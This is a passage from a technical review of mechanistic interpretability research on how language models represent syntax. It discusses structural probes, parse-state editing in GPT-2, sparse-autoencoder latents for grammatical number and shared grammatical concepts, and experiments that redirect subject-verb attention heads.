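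Rotating all the points of a sentence together within the probe's space would come closer to separating the two descriptions, because it would change the direction of every feature while keeping every distance the same. If the model's predictions stayed the same, later layers would be using only the arrangement of the points. This is possible in principle, because an attention head scores a pair of tokens as $h_i^{T}Mh_j$ for a fixed matrix $M$. With $M=B^{T}B$, that score is the inner product of the probe's two points, and rotating them together doesn't change it. If the predictions got worse, the result would be harder to interpret, since the rotation would also scramble anything else in the same subspace.

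### Editing parse states in GPT-2

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, made an early attempt to steer a model with a distance-based probe. They began with sentences such as "Even though the band left the party went on", in which readers first take "the party" as the object of "left". Up to "party", the structural probe also joined "party" to "left" in GPT-2. The vector for "went" was then closer to the vector for "party" than the vector for "left" was, so the spanning tree dropped the edge between "party" and "left", even though the earlier vectors had not changed.

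They then trained probes to predict the steps of a parser that reads left to right and keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser either links the top two trees or adds the next word. A geometric probe favoured a link when the distance between the two top words fell below a threshold, and used the words' depths to decide the link's direction. A second probe passed the two words' vectors to a small neural network, with no assumption about distances. A third had no stack and attended to all the earlier words. The neural-network probe parsed better than the geometric one.

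Eisape and colleagues changed GPT-2's activations in small steps, each in the direction that made a probe assign more probability to a chosen parse. When they used the neural-network probe, continuations that fit the parse became more likely at several layers of both the smallest and the largest GPT-2. The effect was largest at layer 2 of the smallest model, where continuations such as "went on" became about 8 times as likely. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20. A factor of 8 is 3 bits.) Edits guided by the other two probes did not change the predictions in the expected way. Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms, and suggest that the model's parsing may rely on a stack but not necessarily on geometry.

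The failure of the geometric edits counts against the distance description, but the edits tested it imperfectly. The gradient of $\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$ with respect to $h_i$ is $2B^{T}B(h_i-h_j)$, so a step that brings two words together weakens every feature in which they differ. When a word changes its head in the ancestor code, some features disappear and the rest keep their full strength. An edited vector may therefore correspond to no word in any tree, and later layers need not respond to it as they would to a new attachment. Moving the word to its exact position under the other parse would avoid this problem.

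Tucker, Qian and Levy had edited activations with probes a year earlier. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the edits could change behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not consistent across models and probes.

### Probe accuracy and grammar tests

Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene. They asked whether models whose trees a probe recovers well also do well on tests of grammar. Their benchmark, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. For each of the 32 models they trained a structural probe, an orthogonal structural probe and a probe that picks out each word's head. They scored the probes by the share of edges recovered on the acceptable sentences and fitted regressions across the models. The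 fits they report correspond to these correlations:

| Grammar test | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Question words and their gaps | about 0 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Reflexives ("the girls praised themselves") | 0.54 | 0.62 | not significant |

Only the two correlations for reflexives are statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even these, because a control probe trained on similarity in word meaning predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms. They conclude that the accuracy of linear probes for syntax does not predict performance on targeted grammar tests.

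This is weaker evidence against the distance description than it sounds. All 32 models could use tree geometry and still differ on BLiMP for other reasons, and their overall BLiMP scores don't vary much. The edge score is also the wrong measure here, because the head-only code gets a perfect edge score.

In a second analysis, Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult test sets and checked whether the structural probe had found the edge that should decide each case, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four, for most models, only one of the probe and the model was right on 40% to 60% of the sentences. Two unrelated coin flips would differ 50% of the time. A model that relied on the edge should fail more often where the edge is missing, so this result counts more strongly against the idea that models use these edges. This evidence would be weaker if the probe often missed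 edges that the model does represent, and probes are known to favour nearby words.

### Edits in newer models

Chen and Chin come close to intervening on probe distances in current models. They replaced the main verb's activation and measured the resulting change in the probe's distances, in the layers around the one where the effect had been strongest without any edit. They did not measure whether the predicted words changed, so it is still unknown whether later layers use the distances.

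*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does measure behaviour. It approximates a network's representations as sums of fillers bound to roles, edits individual components, and observes the output. Roles that record only a word's place in the sentence had approximated the representations reasonably well, so the edits might have worked by moving words around. A test on turning active sentences into passive ones and changing their tense ruled this out, because edits had high accuracy when they respected sentence structure and low accuracy when they respected only linear order. This favours features that identify words by role over features that identify them by position. The test doesn't address distances, because the edits exchanged components of a representation without moving a word relative to the others.

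### Switching grammatical number

Experiments on latents have mostly dealt with properties simpler than tree structure, and grammatical number is the best-studied example. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced number through Pythia-70m, from the noun to the choice of verb. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention block and every feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They then paired sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and copied a latent's value from one into the other.

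They scored each edit on 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "is" and "are", by how far it moved the model's preference from one form towards the other. Edits that also changed how likely the model was to produce a verb at all got a lower score, so the score also reflects how selective each edit was.

Lowering a latent for plural nouns on the subject made the model favour singular verbs, and raising it made the model favour plural ones. In openings such as "The dogs that the woman sees", the strongest latent in the word embeddings moved the preference 64% of the way from plural to singular, but only 21% of the way from singular to plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov found hardly any latents that mark singular nouns, and infer that the model treats singular as the default. They found that plural marking also dominated in the embedding latents of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, though the strongest latent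 in Llama usually shifted the preference more toward plural than toward singular.

The model uses heavily overlapping latents for plural subjects in main and embedded clauses, but its latents for producing verbs differ between clause types. When the subject is the last word, as in "The man that the dogs", the model doesn't need attention to carry the subject's number, and it uses some verb-producing latents that it doesn't use elsewhere. When other words separate the subject from the verb, attention carries the number to the last word, either directly or through the word right after the subject. The second route ends in a plural-verb latent that the model uses only in these sentences. Per-token features are enough to describe all of this, but they are less abstract than a single feature meaning "my subject is plural".

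Editing a latent can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that latent for the task. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the last word of openings like "The dogs that the woman sees". Without an edit, though, its value followed the grammatical number of "woman", so the model does not use it to make the next verb agree with "dogs". They therefore also require a latent's ordinary values to separate singular from plural sentences. Good reconstruction can't replace this check, because SAEs trained on an untrained copy of Pythia-70m explained about as much variance as those trained on the real model.

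### Latents shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using parsed text in 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model and a classifier for each property in each language, then found the 32 latents that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these latents were the same across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

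Removing all latents shared by at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. These figures measure only what a classifier can read, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested behaviour. While a model was translating a sentence, they set one latent to a multiple of its usual maximum and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing a single latent was often enough, and the classifiers for other properties rarely changed their answers.

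The method needed more than one latent for some concepts, and the strength of the intervention had to be tuned for each concept and language. Values far outside the normal range sometimes produced nonsense. Some latents that strongly affected a classifier had little effect on the text the model wrote.

The results give the reduction some support because they show that a model can use per-token features that keep their meaning across sentences, which any fixed naming scheme needs. But a token's number, gender and tense don't identify another word. The classifiers also worked on the sum of all the vectors in a sentence, so they could detect a plural without detecting which word was plural.

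### Agreement across an intervening noun

Subject-verb agreement seems to require more than features of single tokens. After "The dogs in the park", the verb must be plural even though the nearest noun is singular, so the model has to find the right noun. This looks like evidence that it uses the parse tree.

It isn't evidence of a stored distance, however, because if attention copies "plural" from "dogs" to the last word, later layers need only that feature to choose "are". The results for Pythia-70m fit this account. Editing the plural latent on the noun changed the plural-verb latent on the last word, and with it the choice of verb. The copying is also rather indiscriminate. In longer sentences with a plural subject, a plural latent appeared on all the words of the clause that followed, where it interfered with embedded verbs. Removing it from the last word of openings like "The boys that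 the mother" increased the model's preference for the correct singular verb.

The obvious reply is that the copying must itself select the right noun, since "park" has a number too. That selection may happen in attention, where the score for a pair of words depends on both. But the score is computed from the two words' vectors, so one can expand it in terms of their latents just as one can expand the probe distance. Leaving out the SAE's constant and its errors, it is

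$$h_i^{T}Mh_j=\sum_{f,g}a_{if}\,a_{jg}\;d_f^{T}M\,d_g .$$

A large entry for the pair "about to produce a main verb" and "main-clause subject" would select the right noun using labels alone. Hanna and Mueller found latents for subjects, so at least some labels of this kind exist.

Tree distance alone would not be enough to select the noun that the next verb must agree with. In "The dogs that the woman sees", the last word is one edge from its subject, "woman", and one edge from "dogs", which its clause describes. Depth would distinguish them, because "dogs" is the shallower noun. But depth fails in "The man that the dogs in the park", where the next verb must agree with "dogs", which is neither the shallowest noun nor the deepest. Here the model needs the latest subject that still lacks a verb, which is closer to the parser's stack than to either distance or depth.

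Solinsky and Pakhomov searched directly for the features that select the subject. They trained SAEs on the query and key vectors, which an attention head uses to compute its scores, and chose a head that carries 56% of the effect of the plural-noun latent on the main plural-verb latent. When they removed the 1,024 features of its query vector one at a time, about 11.0% of the removals cut the link between the two latents by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals of random directions. They concluded that these SAEs were not useful for studying attention, so what selects the subject is unknown even in a model this small.

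### Redirecting the attention heads

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested the selection by changing the attention. Earlier work had found four heads in GPT-2 small that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun. They used 48 sentences such as "The woman by the window is", each with one continuation that fits the subject ("amused") and one that fits the other noun ("dusty").

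Let $P$ be the probability of the subject's continuation when the choice is between those two words. They rescale it as

$$\sigma=\frac{P-P_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{subject}}-P_{\text{other}}},$$

where $P_{\text{subject}}$ comes from "The woman is" and $P_{\text{other}}$ from "The window is". A value of 1 means that the model continues the full sentence as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 as if the window were. If the reference values were 0.9 and 0.1, for example, a $P$ of 0.85 would give a $\sigma$ of 0.94.

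The average was 0.94 without any edit and 0.72 with the heads redirected. If these heads alone chose the subject, redirecting them should have brought the average below 0.5, but that happened in only 4.7% of the resampled datasets. Timkey and Linzen compared the four heads with random sets of four others. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of resamples on the two-word measure, which fails their 5% threshold, and in 3.5% on a measure that uses the whole distribution over next words, which passes.

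These heads evidently have some influence, but the model doesn't depend on them to find the subject. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network hold the same information, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. The first explanation is possible because they redirected the heads only at the verb. Earlier attention could have carried information about the subject to "by", "the" or "window", and other heads could have passed it on to the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov saw grammatical number spread to later words in this way, though in a different model.

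The experiment shows that these four heads aren't the only route, but it doesn't show what information the selection uses. One could test the probe's subspace by exchanging the points of "woman" and "window" within it, at every layer before the verb's attention, and leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. If the model then assigned "dusty" the higher probability, the selection would depend on something in that subspace. The same exchange in random subspaces of equal size would show how much of the effect comes merely from disturbing the vectors.
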